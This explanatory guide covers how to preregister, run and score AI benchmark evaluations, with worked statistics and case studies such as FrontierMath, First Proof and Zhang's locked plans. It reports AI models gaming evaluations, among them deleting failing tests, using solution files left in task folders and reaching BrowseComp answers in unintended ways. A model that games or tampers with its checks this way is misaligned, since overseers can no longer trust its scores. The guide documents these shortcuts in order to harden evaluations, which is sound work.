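A proof checker is a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. It is extremely reliable at this, but it can't show that the formal problem matches the textbook problem it was translated from. Suppose the person translating a problem accidentally requires a whole number to be both greater than 5 and less than 3. No such number exists, so any statement about "all such numbers" is trivially true. The checker will accept a one-line proof, and the model will get credit for a hard problem it didn't solve.

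With unit tests, evaluators also have to worry about the model interfering with the scoring. NAAIMES lists shortcuts such as deleting failing tests and finding solution files left in the test environment. Keeping the tests on a separate machine prevents the model from deleting them. To prevent it from finding solutions, evaluators have to isolate the test environment carefully and check that it contains none.

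Wrong answer keys can distort more than the headline score. Researchers at Princeton University found grading errors in τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains that an agent that is confident and right will look overconfident if the key is wrong. When they used only tasks without known grading errors, almost every agent looked better at predicting its own successes and failures.

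A judge model is an AI model that grades another model's answers. Using one is a cheap way to score essays or reports, but its mistakes may be hard to notice in a total score. Suppose a judge accepts 95 percent of correct answers and 10 percent of incorrect ones. If the true share of correct answers is *p*, the judge will on average accept a share of 0.95*p* + 0.10(1 − *p*). A model that is right 90 percent of the time will then score 86.5 percent, and one that is right 40 percent of the time will score 44 percent, so the two models will look more alike than they are. At a true rate of 70 percent, the score is 69.5 percent because the two kinds of error almost cancel. Someone who compared only the totals would think the judge was nearly perfect.

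People can estimate both error rates by regrading a random sample of answers that includes some the judge accepted and some it rejected. NAAIMES recommends comparing every judge model's grades with human grades in this way. It also mentions prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that uses human grades on a sample to correct the total from the judge's grades on all the answers.

Evaluators must also plan for the judge model becoming unavailable. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights group, tested whether language models steer homebuyers towards different areas based on their race. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) warns that a provider may retire the judge model and break the evaluation, which it calls a significant challenge. NFHA recommends writing down in advance how to replace the model. Staff who read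 the raw data also found made-up content and broken prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed.

The evaluator in the example doesn't need a judge because the tasks have numerical answers. To make guessing harder, the script runs each program on the data file that the model saw and on a second file with the same columns but different numbers. A task counts as solved only if the program gives the right answer for both files. The second file doesn't protect against a mistake in the method used to produce the answer key, because someone who forgot to remove duplicate rows from the first file probably forgot to do so in the second.

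### Refusals, crashes and time limits

Suppose the model solves 140 tasks, fails 46 and refuses to attempt 14. If refusals count as failures, it has solved 140 of 200, or 70 percent. If the evaluator leaves them out, it has solved 140 of 186, or 75.3 percent, and passes the company's threshold. An evaluator who decides how to count refusals after the run can therefore decide whether this model passes.

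How to count refusals depends on the claim being tested. An analyst who gets a refusal has no answer, so the evaluator in the example counts refusals as failures. In a test of whether a model could help someone do harm, a refusal may hide an ability that a more skilful user could bring out, so it makes more sense to look for a way around refusals during tuning and to report separately how many remain. In both cases the evaluator should record whether the developer's safeguards were switched on.

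The same reasoning applies to other incomplete runs. A model that runs out of time or submits a program that doesn't start has failed the task, but if the harness crashes or the provider's service goes down, the model never had a proper attempt. The evaluator lets the harness automatically restart a task interrupted this way, up to three times and before anyone sees a score. The restart rule must depend on a recorded error message, because a person deciding which runs "looked broken" would probably look harder at the failed ones.

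### What one run of 200 tasks can show

If the model solves 140 of the 200 tasks, its score is 70 percent. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary if the evaluator collected another 200 tasks of the same kind. In this case, it is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 points. The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 63.6 to 76.4 percent. Since the interval includes the 75 percent threshold, the model could miss the threshold in this test and still meet it on tasks of this kind in general. Halving the interval's width would take 800 tasks.

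NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) separates two quantities that people often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The simple formula above suits generalized accuracy but gives too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy. If the model always solves 120 of the 200 tasks, never solves 40, and solves the other 40 half the time, the standard error of its score on those same tasks would be only 1.6 points. In NIST's comparison of models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, some pairs could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

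The company's analysts will bring new questions, so the evaluator registers generalized accuracy and the wider interval. NIST also demonstrates a more complex statistical model that often gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions about the tasks. For one model and one run, the simple formula is easier to check.

A single run also can't show whether the model would fail the same tasks again. This matters because the analysts could learn to avoid a fixed set of difficult questions, but not failures that change from run to run. The researchers at Princeton University ran each task five times for this reason. In the example, the company's decision depends only on the overall share, so the evaluator spends the money on more tasks instead of repeats.

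The decision rule applies the 75 percent threshold to the score itself (the point estimate), so the model passes if it solves at least 150 tasks. A model that would solve 70 percent of such tasks in the long run has about a 7 percent chance of passing by luck. A model with a long-run rate of 75 percent passes slightly more than half the time, and one at 80 percent passes about 97 percent of the time.

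The company could instead require the whole confidence interval to lie above 75 percent. The model would then need to solve 161 tasks, and a model that solves 80 percent of tasks in the long run would fail more than half the time. Because analysts will check the tool's output, the company accepts that a few weak models will pass by luck in order to avoid rejecting good ones. A safety threshold may need a different rule, because passing a weak model and rejecting a good one have different consequences there.

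These probabilities assume one registered run. Suppose instead that the evaluator tests ten equally good setups, each with a long-run rate of 70 percent, and reports the best score. If their errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will be on average 1.54 standard errors above the true rate. With a standard error of 3.2 points, the reported score would average about 75 percent with no improvement in the model. Each setup has a 7 percent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.93^10, or about half.

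Errors would be independent if each setup had its own 200 tasks. When all ten setups share the same tasks, an unusually hard set lowers all their scores together, and picking the best one gains less. If the correlation between any two scores is *ρ*, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). With the 40 uncertain tasks above, *ρ* is about 0.76, which reduces the gain to the 2.4 points mentioned earlier for ten prompts. The gain is closer to 5 points when setups tend to succeed on different tasks, because their scores are less correlated. Even 2.4 points is almost five tasks, which could easily decide whether a model passes.

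### Agreeing in advance on how to handle faulty tasks

The best time to find faults is before the run, when nobody knows which correction would help the model. In the example, an analyst who wrote none of the tasks solves 50 randomly chosen ones without seeing the answer key. One of the analyst's answers differs from the key, and the evaluator finds that the key is wrong and corrects it. One error in 50 suggests about three more among the remaining 150 tasks, but the true number could plausibly be as high as 15. Checking those tasks too would take roughly 15 minutes each, and the evaluator should do it if there is time.

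Some faults will probably go unnoticed until someone studies the model's answers. NAAIMES tells evaluators to document such problems and consider whether to rerun part of the test. By then they may know the score and how far it is from the threshold, so the plan needs a clause that leaves them as little choice as possible about how to respond.

The clause starts by defining a task as faulty if its stored answer is wrong, its wording allows more than one answer, a file is broken, or the script rejects a correct program. Being too difficult doesn't make a task faulty. Without this limit, an evaluator disappointed by the score could find something unfair about almost any failed task.

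If the evaluator confirms a reported fault, two reviewers recheck all 200 tasks. They work from the question and the data, without seeing the model's programs or knowing which tasks it solved. This full two-sided audit would take each reviewer about 50 hours. For a larger benchmark, the evaluator could instead register an audit of a random sample of passed and failed tasks. After the audit, the evaluator re-scores the stored programs and publishes the old and new scores together.

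The clause also needs a threshold beyond which the company stops relying on the benchmark. The evaluator sets this at more than 20 faulty tasks, or 10 percent, because that many corrections could move the score by more than the 6-point margin of error. Another evaluator might reasonably choose 10 tasks or 30, but any number chosen after the run would be hard to defend.

### The example plan

With these choices made, the whole plan fits on about two pages. The prompt and the tuning log go in attachments.

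| Field | Registered entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | On one attempt, the model answers at least 75 percent of routine questions about a single customer table. The claim does not cover messy data, several linked files or questions that need clarification. |
| Decision | Whether the company lets its analysts use the model for routine questions. Analysts will continue to check its output. |
| Model | examplemodel-4-2026-11-02, through the developer's own service, with standard safeguards on. Run dates: 14 to 16 December 2026. If the developer withdraws this version first, the evaluator files an amendment before running another. |
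| Tasks | Version 1.0.0, 200 unpublished coding tasks that two of the company's analysts wrote between August and October 2026. A third analyst solved 50 of them independently, which led to one correction before registration. |
| Development history | Ten setups on 55 tuning tasks, after exploration on 5 others. None of these 60 tasks appears in the test. The attached log gives every setup and its score. |
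| Setup | The attached prompt, word for word. Python with standard data libraries, no internet access, the developer's default settings. |
| Budget | One attempt per task, with a limit of twenty minutes and 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). |
| Primary outcome | The number of tasks solved on the single attempt, divided by 200. |
| Secondary outcomes | The share of tasks refused, the share that reached a limit, and the average cost per task. None of these affects the decision. |
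| Scoring | A script runs each program on the original data file and on a hidden second file. The model solves the task if both outputs match the key after rounding to two decimal places. Commas and currency signs don't matter. |
| Refusals and invalid outputs | Refusals, time-outs, missing programs and programs that don't run all count as failures. |
| Technical errors | If the harness or the provider's service records an error, the harness restarts the task, up to three times. If the third restart also fails, the task counts as a failure and the report lists it. |
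| Statistics | The score with a 95 percent interval, using the standard error √(*p*(1 − *p*)/200), as an estimate for similar tasks in general. |
| Decision rule | The model passes if the point estimate is at least 75 percent, which means 150 tasks solved. The interval appears in the report but does not change the decision. |
| Faulty tasks: definition | A wrong stored answer, wording that allows several answers, a broken file, or a script that rejects a correct program. Difficulty is not a fault. |
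| Faulty tasks: audit | One confirmed fault triggers a check of all 200 tasks. Two reviewers work without seeing the model's programs or results. A third settles disagreements. |
| Faulty tasks: correction | The evaluator corrects the key where there is one right answer and removes the task where there isn't, then re-scores all the stored programs. The report gives both scores. The decision follows the corrected score, with 75 percent of the remaining tasks as the threshold. If more than 20 tasks are faulty, the company makes no decision from this version. |
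| Other analyses | The evaluator may explore the results freely and will label anything not listed here as exploratory. |
| Publication | The company publishes the score, this plan and all departures from it, whether or not the model passes. |
| Declaration | Nobody has run this model on any of the 200 test tasks. |

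## Locking the plan so that others can check it

The evaluator in the example now has a two-page plan. Locking it should let outsiders confirm that the plan existed before the results and that nobody has changed it since. A file on the evaluator's own computer shows neither, because the evaluator could edit it and reset its date.

The main methods follow, roughly from weakest to strongest. They work best together, and most of them can't rule out that someone ran the test before writing the plan.

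### Registry entries and hashes

The easiest method is to post the plan in a public registry such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted. The registry records the date and keeps the original text available. But publishing the 200 test tasks would let developers train on them, so the public entry has to leave them out. Readers therefore can't tell whether the evaluator later swapped some tasks or changed the answer key.

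A cryptographic hash function solves this problem. It turns a file of any length into a short string, which is 64 characters long for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single answer from 421 to 412 gives a completely different string. Finding another file with the same string by trial and error would take about 2^256 attempts, far more than all the world's computers could make.

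The evaluator can therefore put the hash of the task file in the public plan and keep the file itself secret. After the run, an auditor receives the file and recomputes the hash. If the two hashes match, the auditor knows that this is the file the evaluator registered, including any wrong answers it contains.

Hashing doesn't hide very short secrets. If an evaluator published the hash of the single answer 421, a reader could hash every number up to 999 and find the match almost instantly. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing prevents this. A hash doesn't show when it was made, so someone else must record when it appeared. An evaluator could also publish the hashes of five different plans and later reveal only the one that suits the results.

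Hashes are useful after a run too. *PACE* (2026), which tests an AI system that writes mathematical proofs, stored 306 graded reviews. A script recalculates every score without calling a model and uses hashes to check that the proofs and rubrics have not changed.

### A tagged repository

A code repository stores versions of a project's files, and a tag marks one version by name. The evaluator can use a tag to lock the harness, the prompts and the grading scripts along with the plan.

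The locked plan should also include the versions of outside tools. *SaltBench* (2026), a protocol for testing AI on software with machine-checked proofs, found that the current release of the proof checker Verus failed on 5 of 15 reference proofs known to be good, while the release that came with the benchmark accepted all 15. Without testing the reference proofs, the researchers might have blamed the AI for the tool's failures. *SaltBench* also fixes the random seed that determines the order of the tasks, so others can repeat the draw and confirm that nobody picked tasks by hand.

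Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, locked the plan with both a tagged repository and hashes. Zhang described three worlds with unfamiliar physics to three AI models, which had to work out the rules and make predictions. In one world, a steady push produces a steady speed instead of acceleration.

For each world, Zhang locked the predictions, pass criteria, exact prompts and judging scripts in a single file. The file's header contains its SHA-256 hash. Whenever someone submits a change, an automatic check recomputes the hash and fails if the two differ. Zhang's rule for correcting a real flaw was to leave the old file unchanged and create a new version with its own tag and hash. Anyone can download a tagged version and repeat the calculation if they know which part of the file to hash (the hash can't cover its own line).

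Zhang's software also checked the model identifier returned with each answer against the registered one, and stopped if they differed. This detects when a provider redirects requests to a newer version, but not when it alters a model and keeps the same identifier.

The lock is better at catching careless edits than deliberate cheating. Someone could change the criteria and the hash together, and the automatic check would still pass. The edit would appear in the repository's history, but owners can rewrite that history, and its dates normally come from their own computers. Zhang also printed the hashes in the paper, but the paper came out after the results. Posting the hashes in a public registry before the run would have shown that the criteria predated it.

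Zhang ran two of the worlds twice, and the headline result for each (6 passes in 15 trials) comes from the second round. Before that round, Zhang added a paragraph to the prompt asking for as few rules as possible, which raised the pass rate. Each round has its own tag in the locked files, so readers can see that there was an earlier attempt.

But locked criteria did not guarantee reliable grading. Two AI judges marked every answer, and Zhang had registered a rule that a human would review the disputed answers if the judges disagreed on more than 25 percent of them all. Disagreement exceeded that threshold in all three worlds. In one, the human sided with OpenAI's model in 14 of 17 disputed cases, and in another with Anthropic's Claude in 10 of 12. Zhang describes pre-registration as a minimum standard.

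### Sealed deposits and encrypted answers

In a sealed deposit, an independent party holds the tasks and releases them only after the evaluator has registered the plan. Unlike a registry, hash or tag, this can prevent early runs of the tasks, provided the evaluator has no other copy. In the example, the company's analysts finished writing the tasks in October and the model has been available since early November, so they could have run the tasks on it at any time in the six weeks before the test. The provider's billing records might reassure an auditor that no one did so from the company's main account, but they would not rule out the use of other accounts.

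Organisers can also post the answers in encrypted form and publish the key later. Everyone can download the encrypted file, so the organisers can't quietly replace it. With some encryption methods, dishonest organisers could prepare two keys that reveal different answers, so it's safer to publish a hash of the readable answers too. Sealed answers show that the organisers fixed the answers in advance, but not how participants produced their solutions or whether the grading was fair.

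First Proof, a series of tests of AI on research mathematics, had both of these problems. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own unpublished research, posted encrypted answers, and decrypted them on 13 February. Anyone could take part, and there was no formal grading scheme. The organisers had tried the questions on commercial models beforehand. Although they had opted out of having their data used for training, Google still kept it for 3 days and OpenAI for 30.

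OpenAI published its attempts on 14 February. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, OpenAI first said that at least five were probably correct and later raised this to six, and human mathematicians had worked alongside its models. The FAS Current, a Harvard publication, reports that the organisers found some solutions almost impossible to check and often couldn't tell how much the AI had done alone. A participant who publishes after the answers are public can post a hash of the work beforehand to prove that it was already finished.

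In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore ran the second round themselves, testing four systems on ten new problems through their own cloud account, with no human help allowed. The problem authors registered statements about each problem's novelty and difficulty. Thirty mathematicians then graded the solutions, two or three per solution, without knowing which system had written it.

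A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Some referees were unsure how to tell minor revisions from major ones, so the editors told them to consider whether they would trust another expert to fix the error without checking the correction. This rule is sensible, but the editors seem to have introduced it during the grading. The timing was unlikely to favour any one system, because the systems were anonymous, but it could have changed the pass mark for all four.

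These borderline grades affected the totals. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best system, ProofCouncil, "six or seven" out of ten and ChatGPT-5.5 Pro four to five. *ProofCouncil* (2026), by the system's developers, counts six. But when First Proof (2026) announced the third round in October, it said ProofCouncil had improved by two problems to nine, which implies seven in the second round.

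A technical failure also complicated the comparison. ProofCouncil submitted nothing for the sixth problem because OpenAI's service kept timing out, while ChatGPT's solution to it came from a separate retry. A registered rule for such failures, like the one in the example plan, makes it easier to judge whether two systems had the same chance to solve a problem.

First Proof switched to numerical grades for its third round. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a solution passed if its average was at least 0.5. A blank submission scored zero, so a system could avoid a negative score by admitting it had no solution. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's entry declined five problems and solved three. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. The numerical threshold is clearer than "minor revisions", but one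 referee's grade can still decide a close case. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the second and third rounds, because both the problems and the grading rules changed.

### Who can see the answers

Who holds a sealed file matters, because the holder may also have a model in the test. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. OpenAI had the statements and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI was setting aside.

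Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about this arrangement. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and when it announced the partnership, it did not at first explain who owned the problems or could see them. Epoch AI later acknowledged that it should have been more open. Readers comparing OpenAI's scores with a competitor's needed to know that OpenAI could see most of the answers, although none of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems.

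The part of FrontierMath that Epoch AI held back allows a rough check. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes the access OpenAI had by then and gives GPT-5.4 Pro's score on each part.

| Part of FrontierMath | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch AI holds back the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

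If OpenAI had trained the model on the solutions it held, the model should do better on those problems than on the held-out ones. It did better in Tiers 1–3 and worse in Tier 4, but neither difference is statistically significant. The comparison includes too few problems to rule out a substantial advantage. In Tiers 1–3, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 5 points in favour of the held-out problems to 25 points in favour of the problems OpenAI had solutions for.

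OpenAI could also see the statements of the 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, so it could have practised on similar ones. For Tier 4, Epoch AI held back the statements too. Holding back statements can't protect against a shortcut already in the literature, though. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about. Holding back solutions also doesn't correct mistakes in them, and people have since found errors in FrontierMath.

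An evaluator should state who has seen the tasks, who has seen the answers and who paid for them. First Proof takes money from AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but it kept its problems and solutions unpublished until after the tests. Problem authors in the second round also agreed not to work for AI companies while contributing.

### Registering before the model exists

One way to rule out an early run is to register the plan before anyone outside the developer can use the model. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) presents a protocol based on this idea for researchers who use language models to label data, such as a nutritionist who asks a model to compare food diaries. These researchers can try prompts on existing models until one gives the result they want, then register that prompt.

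Under the protocol, researchers first settle their procedure using current models. They then register the prompts, settings, analysis and rules for invalid answers, along with a rule for which future models are eligible. The eligibility rule might specify certain model families, a maximum price, a minimum benchmark score and how to handle a new model family. It must be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a new release qualifies. The researchers then run the registered analysis on the first eligible model released after registration.

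Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known true values. In the first, models classified each of 100 peer reviews as written by a human or an AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the researchers took the true share of AI-written reviews to be zero. In the second, models selected the day with fewer calories from each of 100 pairs of food diaries. Nothing had happened between the two days to change what people ate, so the second day should have fewer calories in about half the pairs.

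The researchers ran 20 models from four companies in 11 configurations, which differed in prompt wording, examples, randomness settings and whether the model saw one item or ten at once. A result counted as manipulated if a model labelled at least 3 percent of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day at least 53 percent of the time. The researchers then checked whether the same configuration also produced a false result on the next model released.

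| Task | Manipulated results | Stopped by the next model | Share stopped | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9% | 53.5–87.5% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 72.7% | 58.2–83.7% |

They also followed their own protocol. They registered the study on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven configurations had produced false results on the previous model, GPT 5.4, and six of them did not do so on Grok 4.20. GPT 5.4 was not among the pilot models listed in the registration, but this hardly matters, because five configurations had produced false results on GPT 5.3 Chat, released two days before GPT 5.4, and none of them did so on Grok 4.20.

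The diary percentages need more caution because the 53 percent threshold is so low. Thomas and colleagues chose it deliberately to catch small shifts, but a model that guessed at random would reach it about 31 percent of the time. An ordinary significance test would require 59 percent, and only 2 of the 44 manipulated results reached that. After a manipulated result, the next model crossed the 53 percent threshold 27 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent across all valid diary results. So a configuration that crossed the threshold on one model had almost no better chance than usual on the next, which is good for the protocol. But many of the 44 were probably chance fluctuations, and a prompt that had a stronger effect on one model might work on the next model too more often.

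A researcher could also try to choose a configuration likely to carry over to the next model. Thomas and colleagues simulated two such strategies, and the protocol still stopped at least 60 percent of manipulated results. Within each company's models, it stopped at least half, though some of these groups were very small. They also created diary samples with a real difference between the days, and a test with the next model detected it about as often as a repeat with the same model. The median wait for a new model was about ten days. It remains unclear how well the protocol works for tasks with more than two possible answers.

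Waiting for a newer model without registering a plan would not be enough. Four of the six models released after the registration still gave a false result in at least one configuration, and a researcher free to search across configurations could have found it.

The protocol suits claims that don't depend on a particular model. If the question is how many peer reviews AI wrote, or whether language models in general show anchoring, any sufficiently capable model can serve as the next test. But the company in the example wants to know whether examplemodel-4 can answer its analysts' questions, and it can't learn that by testing examplemodel-5. A safety team deciding whether to release a model likewise has to test that model. The registered prompt also may not suit a newer model, because it was written for older ones.

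Evaluators of a particular model can still use the same timing. They can register the tasks, scoring and tuning budget before the developer gives them access, then tune the prompt on separate tasks and run the test. The company could have done this in October, when its tasks were ready and the model had not yet come out. Outsiders would then have had much better evidence that nobody had tried the test before registering the plan.

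### Keeping a hazardous plan private

Some plans are too dangerous to publish in full. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon might list the steps that are hardest to get right, and the answer key might explain how to do them. The evaluator can split such a plan into a private part and a public part. The private part contains the tasks, prompts and answers. The public part lists the model, the number of tasks, the primary outcome, the decision threshold, the date and a hash of the private part. The hash is computed with a secret random string so that nobody can use it to confirm guesses about the private contents.

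Privacy makes it easier to register several plans and reveal only the best. If each manipulated configuration had a 27 percent chance of working on the next model, independently of the others, a researcher who secretly registered five would have about a 79 percent chance that at least one worked. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate entries and that OSF makes private registrations public after an embargo. But automatic publication doesn't suit a plan that must stay secret, and an evaluator could evade the duplicate check by using several registries.

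A better solution is to deposit the private part with an organisation that can handle dangerous material, such as a government testing institute. The institute can record the date, confirm how many plans the evaluator has deposited for that model, and let cleared reviewers compare the plan with the final report. The public still has to trust the institute, but no longer has to rely only on the evaluator's word.

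## Running the evaluation and recording departures from the plan

Something usually goes wrong during a run of 200 tasks. The provider's service may fail, the model may refuse a task, or a file may be in the wrong folder. The evaluator must then decide how to handle the affected tasks. Readers can trust that decision more easily if the evaluator makes it before seeing the score.

### The order of work

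In the example, the work could go like this:

| Step | Date | What may still change | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot on the 60 development tasks | Until 9 December | Prompt, tools, limits, scoring script | The evaluator |
| Close the pilot | 10 December | The wording of the plan, but not the setup | The evaluator |
| Lock the plan | 11 December | Nothing without a dated amendment | The evaluator, in public |
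| Run the 200 test tasks | 14 to 16 December | Restarts after recorded technical errors | The harness, automatically |
| Check the data | 17 December | Repairs to damaged runs | A colleague who has seen no scores |
| Compute the score | 18 December | Nothing | The scoring script |
| Explore | From 18 December | Any new analysis, labelled exploratory | Anyone |

The pilot should test the scoring as well as the prompt. The evaluator can submit a correct program, an empty file, a refusal and a program that always prints zero, and check that the scoring script passes only the correct program. When the pilot ends, the evaluator should date the log and exclude the pilot's outputs from the final result.

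After locking the plan, a team may still need to make small repairs. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, registered four studies of software that searches for better prompts for a fixed model. They allowed a repair only if it didn't change the requests, how answers were read, the scoring or the order of calls. Each repair also required a note and a dry run that reproduced the recorded hashes. Any other change needed a new registration. In the second study, a file listing the questions to exclude was missing from the rented computer. The software stopped before anyone had read a result, so they copied the file over, checked its hash and continued.

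During the run, the team can see how many tasks have finished but not how many the model has solved. Carro and colleagues also include a data quality check before the analysis. In the example, a colleague confirms that there are 200 outputs, all from the registered model version, and that no run exceeded its limits. The colleague then counts the empty outputs and searches the records for signs that the model found a solution.

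The colleague should also check what the harness sent to the model. In the experiment that led to Xu and Chen's studies, the harness sent the correct answer along with every question. Repeating the test on new questions did not reveal the fault, because the harness sent those answers too. Audits eventually found it, partly by comparing the length of each request with its expected length, which can be done without knowing any scores.

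### Failure, repeat or exclusion

Suppose the model solves 140 of the 200 tasks, gives wrong answers to 36, refuses 14, runs out of time on 6 and submits nothing readable on 4. The evaluator ran 9 of these tasks twice. A service outage interrupted the first run on 5 of them, and on the other 4 the model opened the analysts' own solution programs, which somebody had left in the task folders. The evaluator deleted the solution programs and repeated all 9 tasks. The model solved 3 of the tasks interrupted by the outage and 2 of the others, and the total of 140 includes these 5.

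The next table shows the score in percent if the evaluator changes how they treat only one kind of event. The first three rows assume that on a second attempt the model would solve 7 of the refused tasks, 2 of the timed-out ones and 3 of the unreadable ones.

| Event | Tasks | Count as failures | Repeat once | Leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 14 | 70.0 | 73.5 | 75.3 |
| Time-out | 6 | 70.0 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
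| Empty or unreadable output | 4 | 70.0 | 71.5 | 71.4 |
| Harness or service fault | 5 | 68.5 | 70.0 | 70.3 |
| Solution found in a folder | 4 | 69.0 | 70.0 | 70.4 |

Most of these differences are small, but together they affect 33 of the 200 tasks. If the evaluator counts all 33 as failures, the score is 135 of 200, or 67.5 percent. If the evaluator leaves them out, it is 135 of 167, or 80.8 percent. The company's threshold of 75 percent lies between the two scores.

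Leaving tasks out amounts to assuming that the model would have solved them as often as the others. Excluding the 14 refusals gives a score of 75.3 percent, which the model would get on the full set only if it had solved between 10 and 11 of the refused tasks. That is generous, since it produced nothing on them. Repeating only the refused or timed-out tasks also favors the model, because it gets a second attempt only where the first one failed.

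Trial statisticians face the same choice when patients stop taking a drug. Suppose a trial randomly assigns 100 patients to a useless drug and 100 to a placebo, and 50 recover in each group. Twenty of the sickest patients on the drug stop taking it because of side effects, and none of them recovers. If the statisticians leave these patients out, the recovery rate on the drug becomes 50 of 80, or 62.5 percent, and the useless drug seems to work. Statisticians who follow the intention-to-treat principle avoid this error by counting every patient in the assigned group, whether or not the patient took the drug.

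The equivalent for an evaluator is to divide by all 200 tasks. This also keeps comparisons fair, because two models that refuse different tasks would otherwise get scores on different sets of tasks. The parallel is weaker for technical faults, because an evaluator can restart a task from exactly the same point, while a trial team can't return a patient to the first day. After a restart, the evaluator doesn't have to guess what the model would have done.

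### Rules for each event

The plan counts refusals and time-outs as failures, but a time-out can also happen because the provider's service is slow. The harness should separately record the time it spends waiting for the service, so the evaluator can tell a slow service from a slow model.

**Empty and unreadable outputs** also count as failures, but the report should list them separately from wrong answers. Xu and Chen gave a small model, Intern-S1-mini, 512 tokens for both its reasoning and its answer on a multiple-choice benchmark. When they turned off the reasoning and allowed 1,500 tokens, its accuracy rose by 40 points. All of the gain came from questions on which the first setup had produced no readable answer, so the low score had mostly reflected the token limit. An evaluator can guard against this by registering a rule that if more than, say, 5 percent of outputs are empty or unreadable,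 the team will look for a fault before computing any score.

After a harness fault, the evaluator repeats the task, as the plan requires. If a fault affects a whole batch, it's safer to repeat the whole batch than to repeat only the runs that look damaged. When a rented computer shut down during one of Xu and Chen's evaluations because the account had run out of money, they discarded the interrupted evaluation and ran it again from the beginning.

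**A model that changes during the run.** Suppose the provider replaces the model after 120 of the 200 tasks, and the old version solved 84 of those 120. Counting the 80 tasks it never attempted as failures gives a meaningless score of 42 percent. If the new version solves 64 of those 80, the combined score is 74 percent, which describes neither version, since the old one scored 70 percent and the new one 80. Scoring the old version on only its 120 tasks gives a fair estimate if the harness ran the tasks in random order, although the margin of error grows from 6.4 to 8.2 percentage points. Since the company could no longer use the old version, the evaluator should file an amendment and run all 200 tasks on the new one.

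A harness that stops when the model identifier changes, like Zhang's, catches only changes the provider announces. Teams that run a model themselves can check more thoroughly. After the shutdown, Xu and Chen had to move to another graphics card of the same type. Following a rule they had registered, they repeated 900 earlier calls for each model and got identical outputs. Most evaluators cannot expect identical text, though. When Xu and Chen ran one model on two different types of card, more than half of its outputs changed, but its accuracy moved by at most one point. The evaluator in the example could repeat the 55 tuning tasks on each day of the run, which would reveal a large change in the model but not a small one.

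If the model found the answers during a run, the original output can't count as a success. It is best to remove the leak and repeat every affected task, whether or not the model passed it. If the evaluator can't remove the leak, the cautious way to support a claim that a model is good at something is to count these runs as failures. In a safety test, the cautious choice is not to count them as failures, because that would make the model look less capable than it may be.

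Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes both treatments. In a correction dated 6 March 2026, the company changed the model's scores on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that take long web searches to answer, after an improved check flagged more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 has similar corrections with the same date.

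| Model and setup | Newly flagged | Treatment | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, single agent | 3 | Marked wrong | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Opus 4.6, multi-agent | 11 | Repeated without the leaks, 8 still correct | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Sonnet 4.6, single agent | 9 | Marked wrong | 74.72% | 74.01% |
| Sonnet 4.6, multi-agent | 11 | Repeated without the leaks, 5 still correct | 82.62% | 82.07% |

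All four corrections are under one point, but how these answers are handled affects comparisons between setups. Each question is worth about 0.08 points. If Anthropic had marked all 11 of these multi-agent answers from Opus 4.6 wrong, the multi-agent score would have been about 85.9 percent, and its advantage over a single agent would have been 2.2 points instead of 2.8. Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent configuration of each model, so its other single-agent scores may still include such answers.

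### How registered studies have handled deviations

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether six models leave out medical information that a user needs. An AI judge scored each answer for omission from 0 (a workable way forward) to 4 (no engagement with the problem). Gringras had registered a plan to exclude empty outputs but scored them 4 in the analysis. All six models then met the criterion for harmful omission, a median score above 0.5. Under the registered rule, only five did, because GPT-5.2's result was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The registered analysis also averaged the scores for each scenario first, so the empty outputs may not explain the whole difference.

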